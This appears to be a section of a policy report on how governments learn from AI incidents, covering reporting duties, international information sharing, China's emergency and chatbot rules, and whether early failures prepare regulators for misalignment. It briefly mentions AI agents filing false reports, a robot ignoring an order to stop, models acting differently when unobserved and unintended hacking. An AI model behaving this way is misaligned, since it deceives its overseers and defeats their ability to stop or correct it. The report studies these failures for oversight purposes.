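Through new reporting duties, a government mostly learns about failures that fall under its own rules. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law will allow 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, none of these rules requires a government to warn other countries.

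Australia learned of the breach of its portal from a five-paragraph email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that notifying the government was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it. Australia is also considering protections for developers that report incidents or near misses, which could encourage them to report problems that nobody else would notice.

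Allied governments do share security advice. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI and cyberattacks. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* lists its recommendations, such as installing security updates faster and restricting access to critical systems. The warning is useful, but it doesn't provide a shared record of incidents. It also can't help with failures that the developer hasn't noticed or disclosed, as was the case with the Australian breach until September.

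Cooperation between the United States and China is weaker. In October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Within the United States, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the federal process for reviewing advanced models is confidential. Outsiders will find it hard to learn from the results if they don't know what the government tests for.

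Ordinary news may be the best channel between the two countries. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported California's suit within a day, including the alleged gap in OpenAI's disclosures. News of the stopped taxis in Wuhan reached American readers just as easily. But engineers usually learn from a news story that a failure is possible, not how to prevent it.

Technical reports are more useful, and Chinese experts do read foreign work. Zhang and colleagues note that a government-affiliated Chinese research institute referred to European, British and company risk frameworks in a November 2025 report on AI security. Ideas about risk therefore do cross borders, but there is no well-documented case of a Chinese or American regulator changing a rule because of an AI failure in the other country.

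### Do early failures teach regulators the right lesson?

Optimists argue that early failures lead governments to build institutions that can later deal with other kinds of failure. China's emergency system is their best example. Since the early 2000s it has divided disaster management into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Officials have used it for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, and the standards committee adopted the same phases for generative AI. A website breach prompted Australia's proposals, but they would cover misaligned behaviour more generally.

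Pessimists argue that regulators prepare for a repeat of the last failure. A company could satisfy the accord on unintended hacking while its agents wrote false reports inside systems they were allowed to use. A city could make sure its taxis pulled over after losing a connection and learn nothing about a household robot that ignores an order to stop. Inspectors who spend time on one problem also have less for others.

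China's early rules for chatbots gave it a process that it could use for other dangers, but directed much of that process towards what chatbots say. The first rules, from 2023, required companies to register public-facing models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. The criteria included upholding "core socialist values" and avoiding discrimination. A 2025 standard covers 31 categories of risk, from content safety to reliability. Zhang and colleagues think China could extend these checks to catastrophic risks, because companies already have to test their models before release, but they are still recommending that regulators require tests for those risks.

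Whether a government's response to early accidents also helps with misalignment depends partly on the measures it chooses. Records of a system's decisions and a duty to report near misses would help investigators with both. A ban on a particular action mostly prevents that action. A permit freeze is useful when a bigger fleet would make a common-cause failure worse, but American regulators can't use one for office agents because companies don't need similar permits to run them.

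Investigators also need the right skills. Someone who can reconstruct a car crash may not know how to read an agent's transcripts or test whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being observed. After the Medicare breach, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate serious incidents would come from. Without such people, a new agency could collect many reports and still miss the pattern in them.

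The optimists have the better argument about records and reporting, because those tools don't require anyone to know the cause of a failure in advance. The pessimists are probably right about attention, at least in the short term. The audits under the White House accord could provide early evidence. If auditors check only whether models broke into other systems, that will support the pessimists. Checking also whether agents report honestly and accept orders to stop would show that the attack on Hugging Face had led to checks on very different failures.
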